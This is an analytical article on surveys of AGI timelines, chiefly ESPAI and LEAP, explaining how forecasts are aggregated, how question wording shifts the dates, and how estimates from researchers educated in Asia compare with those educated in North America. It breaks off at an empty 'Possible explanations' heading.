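# How AGI timeline estimates differ by community, sector and region

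## What do AGI timeline surveys measure?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a loose name for AI that could match or exceed people at most kinds of work, not just in a narrow field such as chess or translation. An AGI timeline is an estimate of when such AI will arrive. Nobody has a proven method for calculating the date, so researchers have collected estimates from people who might have some insight: published AI researchers, staff at AI companies, economists, and people with a good record in forecasting tournaments. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, lists surveys of AI experts going back to 2009 and cautions that its own respondents know the technology well but have no special training in forecasting it.

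AGI timeline surveys can be used to compare groups, such as researchers educated in Asia and those educated in North America, or company researchers and academics. The gap between two groups is the number of years between the dates by which each gives the milestone a 50% chance. That gap is hard to interpret without knowing what a 50% date is, which milestone the respondents had in mind, and whether both groups answered the same question.

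### From one person's answers to a group's date

A researcher answering a survey in 2025 might give a 10% chance that AI will reach the milestone by 2030, a 50% chance by 2045 and a 90% chance by 2080. People usually quote the middle date as her timeline, but it means only that she thinks arrival by 2045 is as likely as arrival later or never. She also sees a 10% chance that AI will not have reached the milestone by 2080. A colleague could share her 50% date but be much more certain about the timing, with a 10% date of 2040 and a 90% date of 2050.

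The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research organisation AI Impacts has run four times, collects three pairs of a year and a probability from each respondent. Half of the respondents receive a fixed-probabilities question, which asks how many years it will take for the probability of an AI milestone to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half receive a fixed-years question, which asks how likely the milestone is by each of three future years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead in the 2022 and 2023 rounds. The two versions are logically equivalent, but people do not answer them as if they were.

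To turn each respondent's three points into a full forecast, the researchers fit a gamma distribution to them, choosing the one with the smallest sum of squared errors. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2018) describes this procedure for the first round, and later rounds kept its main steps. The distribution has two adjustable parameters, so its cumulative curve will often pass near the three points rather than through them. The curve starts at zero and must eventually approach 100%, so it cannot represent a respondent's belief that the milestone may never arrive.

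The researchers then average the curves. If Pᵢ(t) is the probability that respondent i gives to arrival by year t, and N people answered, the aggregate forecast is

P(t) = [P₁(t) + P₂(t) + … + P_N(t)] / N

and the group's 50% date is the year in which P(t) reaches 0.5. Suppose three people give 95%, 40% and 15% for arrival by 2040. The average is 50%, so the group's date is 2040, even though two of the three think arrival by then less likely than not. Other rules for combining answers can give other dates from the same three people.

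In the 2023 round, the aggregate forecast for ESPAI's main milestone reached 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047. These figures are averages of respondents' probabilities, so the second does not mean that half of AI researchers expect the milestone by 2047. The confidence interval around the curve measures how precisely the survey estimated the average, not how closely respondents agreed. Individual forecasts had not converged, but the interval was narrower in 2023 than in 2022 because, as Grace and colleagues point out, more people answered.

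### Three milestones

The main milestone is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which arrives when unaided machines can "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents should set aside tasks where being human is itself the advantage, such as serving on a jury. They should also consider feasibility, not adoption, so machines that could do all the work would count even if no employer had bought one. Respondents also have to assume that scientific activity continues without major disruption, even if they expect a world war to halt research.

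ESPAI asks a separate part of the sample about a second milestone, full automation of labor (FAOL). An occupation is fully automatable when unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers, and FAOL arrives when this is true of every occupation. Again, only feasibility counts. The unit here is the whole job, so a single occupation that is not yet fully automatable is enough to delay FAOL. Respondents also reach the question by a different route. They first give dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then name an occupation they expect to be among the last to become fully automatable, and only then estimate FAOL. The survey does not tell them to assume that science continues undisrupted. Grace and colleagues regard the two milestones as close to equivalent, since machines that outperform people at every task should be able to do every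 job, or nearly every job. Yet respondents put FAOL decades later.

The third definition comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of experts, skilled forecasters and the US public by the Forecasting Research Institute, an organisation that studies forecasting. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), AGI is a commercially available AI system that meets two conditions:

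- It can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labor.

(A footnote to the same post has another wording, with top human performance as the bar, "the vast majority" of non-physical work tasks as the scope, and no limit on cost. The fuller version is the one meant here.)

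Some systems would meet one of these definitions but not another. HLMI has not arrived while human electricians are still better than machines at wiring a house, which is one of the tasks that ESPAI respondents date separately. LEAP's AGI could arrive with no progress on wiring. A system that did the work of a good lawyer at three times the lawyer's price could meet LEAP's cost condition but not HLMI or FAOL, which both require machines to be cheaper than people. If a laboratory had machines capable of every task but kept them off the market, that would satisfy HLMI, and probably FAOL, but not LEAP's definition, which requires a product that customers can buy.

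LEAP's dates are for expert agreement that AGI exists, which will come later than AGI itself if experts are slow to agree. Panelists estimated the chance that more than half of LEAP's panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the year this would happen if it did. The median expert gave an 80% chance of agreement and, if it happened, a median year of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Because these dates are conditional, 2050 is not a 50% date in ESPAI's sense. A forecaster with exactly these views would put the overall chance at 40% by 2050 (80% of 50%) and 60% by 2065. Her unconditional 50% date would fall between those years, probably in the later 2050s.

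Müller and Bostrom (2016) used a looser definition than any of these in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. They asked about machines that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and ESPAI's definition started from theirs. Their respondents' median estimate for a 50% chance of such machines was around 2040 to 2050. Grace and colleagues, who changed the definition from most professions to every task, observed that an easier milestone should get an earlier date, other things being equal. Many surveys call both milestones "human-level AI".

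### The main surveys

Seven surveys supply most of the evidence on differences between groups. Four are rounds of ESPAI, whose organisers invite researchers with recent papers at leading AI venues. The 2016 and 2022 rounds covered two machine learning conferences, NeurIPS (called NIPS in 2016) and ICML. The 2023 round added ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI and the journal JMLR. The Hungarian business news site Portfolio (2026) reports that AI Impacts gathered answers for the fourth round in December 2024 but published them only in September 2026, so the newest ESPAI estimates were more than 18 months old when they appeared.

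The other three come from the Forecasting Research Institute. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) of 2022, experts and superforecasters made forecasts and then debated them. Superforecasters are people selected for high accuracy in earlier tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions. LEAP began in 2025, and its turnout varies by wave. The counts in the table come from LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), but the AGI question is from Wave 8. The institute's survey on AI and the economy, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, appeared in March 2026.

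| Survey | Who answered | When | Milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2016 | 352 authors from two venues | May–June 2016 | HLMI, FAOL |
| ESPAI 2022 | 738 authors from two venues | June–August 2022 | HLMI, FAOL |
| ESPAI 2023 | 2,778 authors from six venues | October 2023 | HLMI (1,714 answers), FAOL (774 answers) |
| ESPAI 2024 | 2,052 replies from authors at six venues, 1,580 of them analysed | December 2024 | HLMI, FAOL |
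| XPT | 89 superforecasters and 80 experts | 2022 | Nick Bostrom's affirmation that AGI exists; a jump in world output |
| LEAP | 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the US public (Wave 2) | Wave 2: August–September 2025; AGI question: April–May 2026 | Agreement among most panelists that AGI exists |
| AI and the economy | Economists and comparison groups | 2025–26 | Economic effects of AI |

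The respondent totals overstate how many answers each date is based on. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that ESPAI shows most questions to only a random 5% to 50% of respondents, to fit more questions into a short survey. The smaller group should resemble the whole sample, though with more noise.

Unlike the other milestones here, XPT's second one does not mention AI. Participants estimated the chance that, by 2100, world output in some year would be more than 15% above the highest level in any earlier year. Forecasters often use such growth as a marker for AI that transforms the economy. But a boom with another cause would also meet the milestone, and AI could do most human work without causing growth that fast, so a low probability may reflect doubts about growth rather than about AI.

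### Which comparisons can carry weight

Comparisons between groups within one survey are the most useful for measuring gaps between those groups. Both groups see the same definition in the same weeks, and the researchers convert their answers into dates by the same rule. ESPAI also assigns question versions at random, so each group should receive about the same mixture. If the two dates still differ, the wording alone cannot be the reason, although two groups can read the same words differently. The difference may also arise because the people who answered are unlike the rest of their group, or because small groups produce erratic averages. In 2016, the three largest regional groups in the HLMI results had only 58 to 68 members each.

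Comparing groups across surveys is much weaker, because several things change at once. ESPAI's 2024 respondents put the 50% date for HLMI at 2042, and LEAP's experts put AGI at 2050. Based on ability alone, HLMI should come later, because it includes physical work and LEAP's AGI doesn't. The LEAP experts may be more cautious, but they also answered sixteen months later, and their question was about a product on the market and the agreement of a panel. Their date is also the median of individual answers, conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. The eight-year gap can't be divided among these causes, so it isn't a measured difference of opinion between the two communities.

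A third design surveys the same people more than once. Because the individuals are the same, a shift in the answers to an identical question means that people changed their minds or answered carelessly one of the times. In LEAP, 264 experts and superforecasters completed both the first and eighth waves, which were about nine months apart. Both waves included a question about how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040, answered on a ten-level scale. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, 74% of participants stayed within one level of their first answer, 15% moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one level. Averages from two separate samples could not have shown that people moved in both directions. However, the question was about AI's impact rather than AGI's arrival date, and people who stay on a panel may differ from those who leave.

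ESPAI's successive rounds fall between the second and third designs. The questions are almost identical each time, which removes the largest problem with comparing surveys. But AI Impacts invites a new set of authors for every round, so a change in the estimated date could come from different respondents as well as changed opinions. The move from two venues to six in 2023 made this a real concern. Grace and colleagues checked and found that respondents from the four added venues held similar views to those from the original two.

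Even within one survey, differences between groups are hard to interpret because the groups overlap. Someone who took a first degree in Beijing, works for an AI company in California and studies AI safety belongs to the Asian-educated, industry and safety groups, so her one answer enters three comparisons. If company researchers were more likely than academics to have studied in Asia, the difference between industry and academia could be partly a regional difference, and adding the two gaps together would count the same people's views twice.

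The 2016 data show such overlaps on a small scale. Grace and colleagues used the place where respondents had been undergraduates as a stand-in for country of origin, and noted that many of the Asian respondents were by then studying or working elsewhere. They also reported that 82% of respondents worked in academia and 21% in industry, which adds up to more than 100%, so some presumably worked in both. A regression can separate overlapping labels only if it includes them. The regression by Grace and colleagues included region, gender, citations, seniority and question version, but not employer or interest in AI safety.

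LEAP, by contrast, seems to give each expert one label, since the groups in its second wave add up to exactly 277: 97 researchers at policy think tanks, 63 computer scientists, 60 economists and 57 people from industry. This makes the groups easier to compare, but an economist employed by an AI company has to be counted under either economics or industry.

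## How much does question wording change the answer?

ESPAI's organisers assign question wordings to respondents at random. Two random groups of AI researchers should hold much the same views, so if they give different dates in answer to differently worded questions, the wording is probably responsible. These differences help readers judge gaps between communities, because a ten-year gap between two groups means less if rewording the question moves everyone's date by twenty years.

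### Tasks or occupations

ESPAI's largest wording effect is between the HLMI question, which is about tasks, and the FAOL question, which is about occupations. In 2023, respondents who received the HLMI question gave a 50% date of 2047, and those who received the FAOL question gave 2116. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports dates of 2042 and 2098 from the December 2024 round.

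| ESPAI round | 50% date for HLMI | 50% date for FAOL | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

In 2016, researchers educated in Asia and those educated in North America gave dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) that were 44 years apart. Asking about occupations instead of tasks moved the date by more than 44 years.

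The order of the two dates is as odd as the gap between them. If machines that can do every task can also do every job, FAOL should arrive no later than HLMI, since HLMI also covers tasks that belong to no particular occupation. The probability of FAOL by any given year should therefore be at least as high as the probability of HLMI, but the respondents' curves put it lower.

In the 2023 forecasts, HLMI and FAOL start fairly close together, reaching 10% in 2027 and 2037. HLMI then takes 20 years to climb from 10% to 50%, while FAOL takes 79, rising about half a percentage point a year. At that rate, a difference of five points in probability moves the date by ten years, so some of the 69-year difference between the 50% dates comes from measuring in years. But the disagreement is also large when measured in probability. If the FAOL curve rose evenly between its 10% and 50% dates, it would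 be at about 15% in 2047, when HLMI is at 50%.

Grace and colleagues say they do not know the reason, and the organisers of the 2024 round were still unsure. There are several possible explanations.

People answering about FAOL have no instruction to assume undisrupted science, so they are free to consider wars, depressions and bans on research, all of which would push their dates back. This probably explains part of the difference, but it is hard to see how it could explain most of it. For this instruction alone to turn 50% into 15% in 2047, respondents would have to see at least a 70% chance that something seriously disrupts science before then, even if disruption ruled out the milestone entirely. (The 15% is a rough figure, but at 25% they would still need to see an even chance of disruption.)

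The questions that come before FAOL may matter more. Respondents first name an occupation that they expect to be among the last to become automatable and estimate a year for it, and their FAOL date cannot sensibly be earlier than that year. Respondents in the HLMI group are not asked to think of the hardest task. In 2023 the largest category of write-in answers was computer and mathematical occupations (91), ahead of the sciences (77) and healthcare practitioners (56), so many AI researchers chose something close to their own work.

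Results from 2016 suggest that the late dates begin even before that step. Respondents expected the occupation of AI researcher to be automated in 80 to 124 years, depending on the region where they had studied, but they expected HLMI, which includes AI research, in 45 years. If the 2016 questions came in the same order as the later ones, these respondents had not yet named a last occupation or read the words "full automation of labor". Asking about an occupation, without the instruction about science, seems to have been enough to produce late dates.

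Respondents may also think of an occupation as more than a list of tasks, since somebody has to decide what to do next, notice when a plan has failed and keep a project going for years. A respondent who thinks of tasks as short and well specified could expect machines to do all of them long before machines can replace an employee. Grace and colleagues allow for this when they suggest that participants may see the two milestones as less closely connected than the survey's designers do.

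Or respondents may be thinking about adoption, even though the question tells them to "Think feasibility, not adoption". "Full automation of labor" sounds like an economy in which machines have taken the jobs. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the forecasting literature, describes FAOL as requiring "not just capability but also economic deployment". If specialists writing about the survey can read FAOL that way, some of the researchers, who spent a median of 16 minutes on the whole questionnaire, probably did too. Nobody has measured how many did.

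The experiment can't separate these explanations because the two questions differ in several ways at once. Random assignment shows that the differences together changed the forecast date, but not which ones mattered. A follow-up could begin to test this by giving the instruction about science to half of the FAOL group, or by asking some of them about FAOL before any single occupation.

ESPAI also provides a third, indirect estimate. Respondents say how long they have worked in their area of AI and how much of the distance to human-level performance the area has covered in that time. If progress continues at the pace each person reports, the median estimate is 19 years from 2023, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL. This modestly supports the HLMI date. Grace and colleagues warn that nobody knows how many areas would have to reach human level before machines could do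 everything, so the agreement may be partly luck.

### Naming the years or naming the probabilities

A second ESPAI experiment is cleaner because the milestone stays the same. In 2023, the 837 people who answered the fixed-years question about HLMI gave a 50% date of 2057, 34 years away. The 875 who answered the fixed-probabilities question gave 2040, 17 years away. ESPAI's published date of 2047 averages all the curves, and a survey using only one version would have reported a date seven years earlier or ten years later.

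Grace and colleagues found that the question version affected answers to all their prediction questions in 2016, as well as in pilot studies. The fixed-years version again gave later HLMI dates in 2022. Psychologists had documented such differences before, but the research did not clearly show which version produces more accurate forecasts, so ESPAI uses both.

Someone who already has a complete forecast in mind will give researchers the same curve with either version of the question. Suppose she gives HLMI a 10% chance within 10 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 40. She answers 10%, 50% and 90% when asked for the probabilities at 10, 20 and 40 years, and she answers 10, 20 and 40 years when asked how long it will take to reach those probabilities.

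Few people have a forecast like that ready. Most have to construct one while answering, and the numbers printed in the question are among the few materials they have. The ESPAI papers do not test how this happens, but there are some plausible routes:

- The fixed-probabilities question asks when the chance will reach 90%, which suggests that it will. A respondent who doubts this has to write "never" or something like it. (ESPAI accepts such answers, and in 2023 it recorded them as 100 million years.) On the fixed-years question, a doubter can simply write a low number.
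- People who are unsure may choose cautious probabilities and let them rise slowly. Someone who answers 10%, 20% and 40% for 10, 20 and 40 years has not said when she would reach 50%. The fitted curve supplies that date, roughly 50 years away.
- The years in the question may look like a hint about which dates the researchers consider reasonable.

If people take hints from the years they are offered, this could contribute a little to the difference between HLMI and FAOL. The last of the three years in the fixed-years question is 40 years ahead for HLMI and 50 for FAOL. Grace and colleagues explain that the 40 was a mistake in an earlier survey, which they kept so that the rounds would stay comparable. But only half of the FAOL respondents were asked the fixed-years question, and a ten-year change in one of three numbers is unlikely to explain a difference of 69 years.

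A 2016 regression on the logarithm of each respondent's median number of years until HLMI includes both answer format and the region of the respondent's first degree. Respondents who saw the fixed-probabilities version gave about 29% fewer years than those who saw the fixed-years version, a difference that was only just statistically significant (p = 0.044). Those with a first degree from North America gave nearly three times as many years as those with one from Asia. A large group gap can therefore exceed the effect of the answer format, but a gap of five or ten years may not, since the format alone changed the estimate by 17 years in 2023.

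Grace and colleagues count effects like these as evidence against the accuracy of the forecasts. If a seemingly unimportant change to a question greatly changes the answers, then even the average answer to one version is a poor guide to the truth. They cite an extreme case in which the organisers of XPT asked college graduates about existential risk from AI. Estimates differed by nearly six orders of magnitude between versions of the question, and were much lower when people saw example odds for other rare events. AI researchers are more used to numbers and know more about the subject, so they may be less affected by such changes. Even so, these effects are a reason to distrust any single date, including 2040, 2047 and 2116.

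### What random assignment protects

Gaps between groups can survive a bias in the level. If a wording pushes everybody's answer back by the same amount, the dates are wrong but the difference between two groups is unaffected, provided that both groups saw the same mixture of wordings. ESPAI's random assignment takes care of this. Let A₁(t) and A₂(t) be the average probabilities that group A gives to HLMI by year t under the two question versions, and B₁(t) and B₂(t) the same for group B. If half of each group sees each version, the difference between the groups' aggregate forecasts is

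[A₁(t) + A₂(t)]/2 − [B₁(t) + B₂(t)]/2 = ½[A₁(t) − B₁(t)] + ½[A₂(t) − B₂(t)]

Each bracket on the right compares people who read the same version of the question. The difference between the versions, A₁(t) − A₂(t), does not appear, so wording alone should not create a gap.

Chance can make the split between the two versions slightly uneven within a group. In a group of 64 people, about the size of ESPAI's main regional groups in 2016, the share receiving the fixed-years version will typically differ from 50% by about six percentage points. If that version adds 17 years, as it did in 2023, a six-point imbalance shifts the group's date by about one year. The main regional groups in 2023 had between 414 and 624 members, so the typical error there was well under a year. ESPAI also discards some unusable answers, such as probabilities that fall over time. This could remove more people from one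 version than the other, but the final counts were 837 and 875, so it probably made little difference.

Random assignment cannot make people understand a question in the same way. HLMI requires machines to be cheaper than human workers, so a researcher who pictures wages in Bangalore is judging against a harder test than one who pictures wages in San Francisco. "Automation" might suggest technical capability to someone at a company and mass layoffs to a labor economist. If one group tends towards one reading, the brackets in the equation will contain differences in interpretation as well as opinion.

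A partial check is to see whether a gap between groups appears under more than one wording. In 2016, for example, researchers educated in Asia gave earlier dates than those educated in North America for both HLMI and FAOL. Misreading only one of the definitions could not produce that pattern, but misunderstanding something they share, such as the clause about cost, could.

Comparisons across surveys lack this protection, so any effect of wording becomes part of the apparent gap between them. ESPAI's date for HLMI and the LEAP experts' date for AGI are eight years apart, which is less than half the shift produced by ESPAI's answer format, even before allowing for the different milestones.

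### Asking what the panel will say

LEAP's organisers want forecasts on some topics, such as the general pace of AI progress, that no official statistic will settle. For these, they ask forecasters what share of LEAP's own panelists will later give a certain answer, and they score and reward the forecasts against the panel's actual answers.

The first LEAP report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), included a question of this kind. Participants read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress, then estimated what percentage of panelists would choose each one, at the end of 2030, as the best match for the state of AI. The average expert answered 23% for rapid and 28% for slow. *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute's accompanying announcement, described the 23% as the chance the average expert gave the rapid scenario.

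Within days, Bouchard (2025) criticised the survey in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objecting first to its scenarios. Even the slow-progress scenario included AI that could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, resolve most customer complaints, and produce a three-minute song as good as a major label's. It also included household robots making coffee and loading dishwashers in some homes. There was no option for less progress, so a sceptic had to choose a description that Bouchard considered close to AGI. One of the report's authors replied that "best matching" also covered slower worlds, and that some people had made the opposite complaint, that the slow scenario had already happened.

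Both complaints show how differently people can read the same paragraph about AI. The software part of the scenario has since come closer to reality. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's Wave 8 post, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model in May 2026 could complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take human experts about three hours. However realistic the scenarios were, their wording could still have influenced the answers. Participants can infer from the labels "slow" and "rapid" what the designers regard as normal, and many people faced with three options will lean towards the middle one. To measure that effect, researchers would need to give a random part of the panel a second version of the question with different scenarios, as ESPAI does with its answer formats.

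On 20 November 2025, Bouchard added a more basic objection, which was that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. An election forecaster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that she will win. In the same way, 23% for rapid progress can stand for very different beliefs:

- One panelist is certain that opinion will be split in 2030 and that exactly 23% will choose the rapid scenario. She sees no chance at all that most panelists will choose it.
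- Another sees a 4% chance of unmistakably rapid progress, in which case 95% of panelists would choose that scenario. Otherwise, he expects 20% to choose it anyway. His average expectation is 0.04 × 95% + 0.96 × 20% = 23%.
- A third sees a 23% chance of progress so rapid that everyone will agree on it, and expects nobody to choose the scenario otherwise.

The third panelist is the only one for whom 23% is also the chance of rapid progress. The question does not settle how she should answer. She could reasonably write 0%, since she thinks the most likely result is that nobody chooses the rapid scenario.

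The report's author at first defended the use of probabilities, arguing that an established line of research uses people's predictions of others' answers. By 2 December the institute had changed the report to say that the average expert thought 23% of LEAP panelists would say that AI most closely mirrored the rapid scenario. The institute made the same change to its announcement, and Bouchard partly credited a blogger called titotal, who had also argued the point and later published a full account of the error. The correction changed what readers could infer from the survey data, but not the data themselves. Anyone who still cites a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030 is using the withdrawn wording.

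Questions about the panel's future vote have another drawback for comparing communities. An economist and a superforecaster who answer them are both predicting what the same few hundred people will say, so they could give the same number even if they disagree completely about AI. A small gap between two groups' answers is therefore weak evidence that they share a view of AI.

LEAP's Wave 8 question about AGI avoids part of the problem by asking for the probability of a majority vote. The answer still depends on how the panel will interpret AGI, and the two descriptions of AGI in the Wave 8 post could lead to different votes. For example, a panelist in 2045 who sees a single expensive system with superb results could vote yes under the footnote's description but no under the main text's.

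### A looser definition

A poll from October 2026 shows how much the definition of AGI can change the answer. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, the publication Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers who had published or contributed to papers on AI and machine learning. It defined AGI as a system that can perform a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not originally trained for. Under that definition, 22.3% said AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years, 19.4% expected it in three to five years, and 3.9% thought it impossible.

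In total, 46.6% of respondents placed AGI within two years or in the past, and 66% within five. The middle respondent therefore expected it in three to five years, around 2029 to 2031. ESPAI's most recent 50% date for HLMI is more than a decade later.

The definitions could account for much of this. "A wide range" of tasks is far less than "every task", and a researcher who watches one model write code, summarise case law and solve mathematics problems could fairly say that it has met the test. Cybernews did not require the machine to do physical work or to be cheaper than a person. It also offered "already exists" as an answer, whereas an ESPAI respondent with that view would have to express it through years and probabilities. Timing also explains part of the difference, since nearly two years of AI progress separate the poll from the last ESPAI round.

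The poll is a weak measure of what AI researchers believe. The 22.3% is 23 people, and even a perfectly random sample would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points. Some of the answers also seem to conflict. According to Playtech, 52.4% of respondents said that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, yet 66% said that it exists or will within five years, so at least 18% must have said both. Some of them may expect the breakthrough very soon, and others may have used a stricter definition of AGI for one question than for the other.

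## Do researchers educated in Asia expect human-level AI sooner?

Researchers educated in Asia expected human-level AI sooner in all three ESPAI rounds with published regional results. The widest regional gap was in 2016, when researchers who took their first degree in Asia gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance of arriving within 30 years, while those who took it in North America gave it a 50% chance within 74 years. Grace and colleagues had 68 respondents in the Asian group, 64 in the North American group, 58 from European universities and 21 from elsewhere. The gap was slightly larger between the two countries with the most respondents. The estimate was 28 years for the 36 people who had studied in China and 76 years for the 53 who had studied in the United States.

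A few people with extreme views can move the average of 64 curves a long way. The 2016 regression guards against this, because it compares individuals and gives extreme answers less weight. With the Asian group as the baseline, the regional part of the result is

log(years) = … + 1.05 × (North America) + 0.52 × (Europe) + …

where each bracket is 1 for people from that region and 0 for everyone else. Since e^1.05 is about 2.9, the first coefficient is the source of the nearly threefold difference between the North American and Asian groups. Its standard error of 0.21 implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.9 to 4.3 times, and the p-value is zero to five decimal places. Europeans came in between, at 1.7 times the Asian figure (p = 0.016).

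Chance is therefore a poor explanation for why the gap exists, but it could have changed the gap's size considerably. If individual probabilities within a group have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, the average of 64 people has a standard error of almost four points. Where a curve rises by half a point a year, a four-point error shifts the date by about eight years. It is safer to describe the 2016 gap as several decades than as 44 years.

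The gap also varied widely between milestones. The table shows each group's estimate of the number of years from 2016 until each milestone had a 50% chance of being reached.

| Milestone | Asia | Europe | North America | North America ÷ Asia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 30 | no figure printed | 74 | 2.5 |
| Truck driver | 10.2 | 13.2 | 10.6 | 1.0 |
| Retail salesperson | 10.0 | 18.8 | 20.2 | 2.0 |
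| Surgeon | 31.4 | 46.4 | 41.0 | 1.3 |
| AI researcher | 109.0 | 80.0 | 123.6 | 1.1 |
| Full automation of labor (FAOL) | 104.2 | 130.8 | 168.6 | 1.6 |

The Asian group gave earlier dates than the North American group in every row, though only by about five months for truck drivers. Europeans gave the earliest date for AI researchers and the latest for truck drivers and surgeons. The individual figures deserve little trust, because only 97 people answered the FAOL question, perhaps 25 to 30 from each main region, and two of the Asian dates contradict each other. The Asian group expected machines to be able to do every occupation in 104 years, but gave 109 years for AI research, which is one of those occupations.

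### Later surveys

In 2016, Grace and colleagues found a striking difference between researchers educated in Asia and those educated elsewhere, and it persisted when the survey was repeated. They had compared several demographic groups, and differences found that way often disappear in a repeat survey.

Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues ran the first repeat of the 2016 survey in 2019 and published it in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). They invited 2,652 authors from the same two conferences, and 524 took part. In a model containing only demographic variables, people with an undergraduate degree from Asia gave 49% fewer years until HLMI than people with one from North America. The 2016 regression implies 65% fewer (confidence interval 47% to 77%). The 2019 figure falls within that interval, so it is not good evidence that the gap had narrowed. The 2019 survey was not fully independent of the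 2016 survey, because it shared two of that survey's authors. Zhang and colleagues also re-surveyed some of the earlier respondents, who now gave later forecasts.

In the 2022 and 2023 rounds of ESPAI, Grace and colleagues again found that researchers educated in Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those educated in North America. The 2023 groups were much larger, with 624 people from Asian universities, 499 from European ones, 414 from North American ones and 72 from elsewhere. The paper plots a curve for each region but does not give the 50% dates. The only figure it gives for the gap is in an appendix, where people from Asian universities expected HLMI 11 years sooner than everyone else combined.

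Portfolio's report on the December 2024 round gives only overall dates. No 2025 or 2026 survey of researchers in China, Japan, India or Europe appears to have asked the HLMI question or a close equivalent. Portfolio mentions a recent survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, but it was designed to study attitudes rather than to collect dates. The 2023 round is therefore the latest with a usable regional figure.

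### Comparing 44 years with 11 years

The published gaps of 44 years in 2016 and 11 years in 2023 use different comparison groups, so they don't show that the gap shrank by three-quarters. The 2016 figure compares Asia with North America, whose researchers gave much later dates than Europeans did in that year's regression. The 2023 figure compares Asia with everyone else, including Europeans.

The 2016 results allow a rough estimate of the gap between Asia and everyone else. On average, all respondents together gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving within 45 years, while the Asian group gave it a 50% chance within 30. By year 45 the Asian group's average was above 50%, so everyone else's must have been below it. The others therefore reached 50% after year 45, more than 15 years later than the Asian group. The gap was probably smaller than the 44 years between the Asian and North American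 groups, because the others included many people who gave earlier dates than the North Americans.

A guess about the Asian curve narrows the range. About 32% of the respondents with a known region came from Asian universities. If their average was 60% in year 45, the average x for everyone else satisfies

0.32 × 60% + 0.68 × x = 50%

and x is about 45%. With the curve rising by between half a point and one point a year, the others would reach 50% five to ten years later, in year 50 to 55. That puts the gap at 20 to 25 years, about half the published figure.

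The 2023 figure of 11 years is also hard to interpret. Grace and colleagues report it just after describing a random sample of 369 respondents whose personal details they had looked up in public sources, but they do not say whether it comes from this sample or from everyone who answered. They also do not say whether it is a difference between 50% dates on the aggregate curves. Only around 230 people in the sample are likely to have answered the HLMI question, so if the figure comes from the sample, it is much less precise than the size of the regional groups suggests.

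If the 11 years is the difference between the groups' aggregate 50% dates, and their curves were about equally steep, the Asian group's date would be around 2040 and everyone else's around 2051. In 2023 the Asian group would then have expected human-level AI in about 40% fewer years than the others, compared with 40% to 45% fewer in 2016. On these rough numbers, the gap hardly changed as a proportion, and it shrank in years partly because everyone's dates moved closer to the present.

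None of this gives the gap between Asia and North America in 2023. It would be more than 11 years if North Americans still gave the latest dates. AI Impacts' summary of the round, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), links to the anonymised responses. If those include each person's region, anyone could calculate each region's date by the same method as in 2016.

### What undergraduate region measures

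A researcher's first degree is a convenient proxy for country of origin because most researchers list it on their websites and it does not change when they move. But a researcher who left Mumbai after her first degree and has worked in California for twenty years is still in the Asian group, while one who grew up in Seoul and went to university in Toronto is in the North American group. The grouping does not account for where researchers work now, which languages they speak or where they get their news about AI.

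How much this matters depends on where people get their expectations about AI. They might get them mainly from the place where they work. Suppose everyone holds the views typical of their workplace, half of the researchers from Asian universities work in North America, and nobody has moved in the other direction. Half of the Asian group would then answer like the North American group, and the published gap in average probability would be only half the gap between people working in Asia and people working in North America.

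If people form their expectations early and keep them, it is better to group researchers by where they studied as undergraduates, because grouping them by workplace would hide part of the gap. Testing this would require comparing researchers from Asian universities who stayed in Asia with those who left. Even that comparison would be imperfect, since people who emigrate to work on AI may have had different views about it before they left. Grace and colleagues do not report HLMI dates for these two groups, and neither did the 2016 paper, so the regional results cannot show what researchers working in Asia expect.

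The early dates were not limited to China. In 2016 the Asian group consisted mostly of 36 people from Chinese universities and 20 from Indian ones. The Chinese group's estimated chance of human-level AI reached 50% in year 28, and the whole Asian group's in year 30, so the 32 people from Asian universities outside China must also have been close to 50% by year 30.

Shorter timelines may not have been specific to Asia. In the 2016 regression, respondents from the Middle East gave about 20% fewer years until HLMI than the Asian group, and those from the remaining regions gave about 23% fewer. Neither difference was significant, and only 21 people came from outside the three main regions, so the true figures could be well above or below the Asian ones. Still, the clearest contrast in 2016 was between North America and almost everywhere else, so perhaps the question should be why researchers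 educated in North America expected HLMI so late.

### Possible explanations

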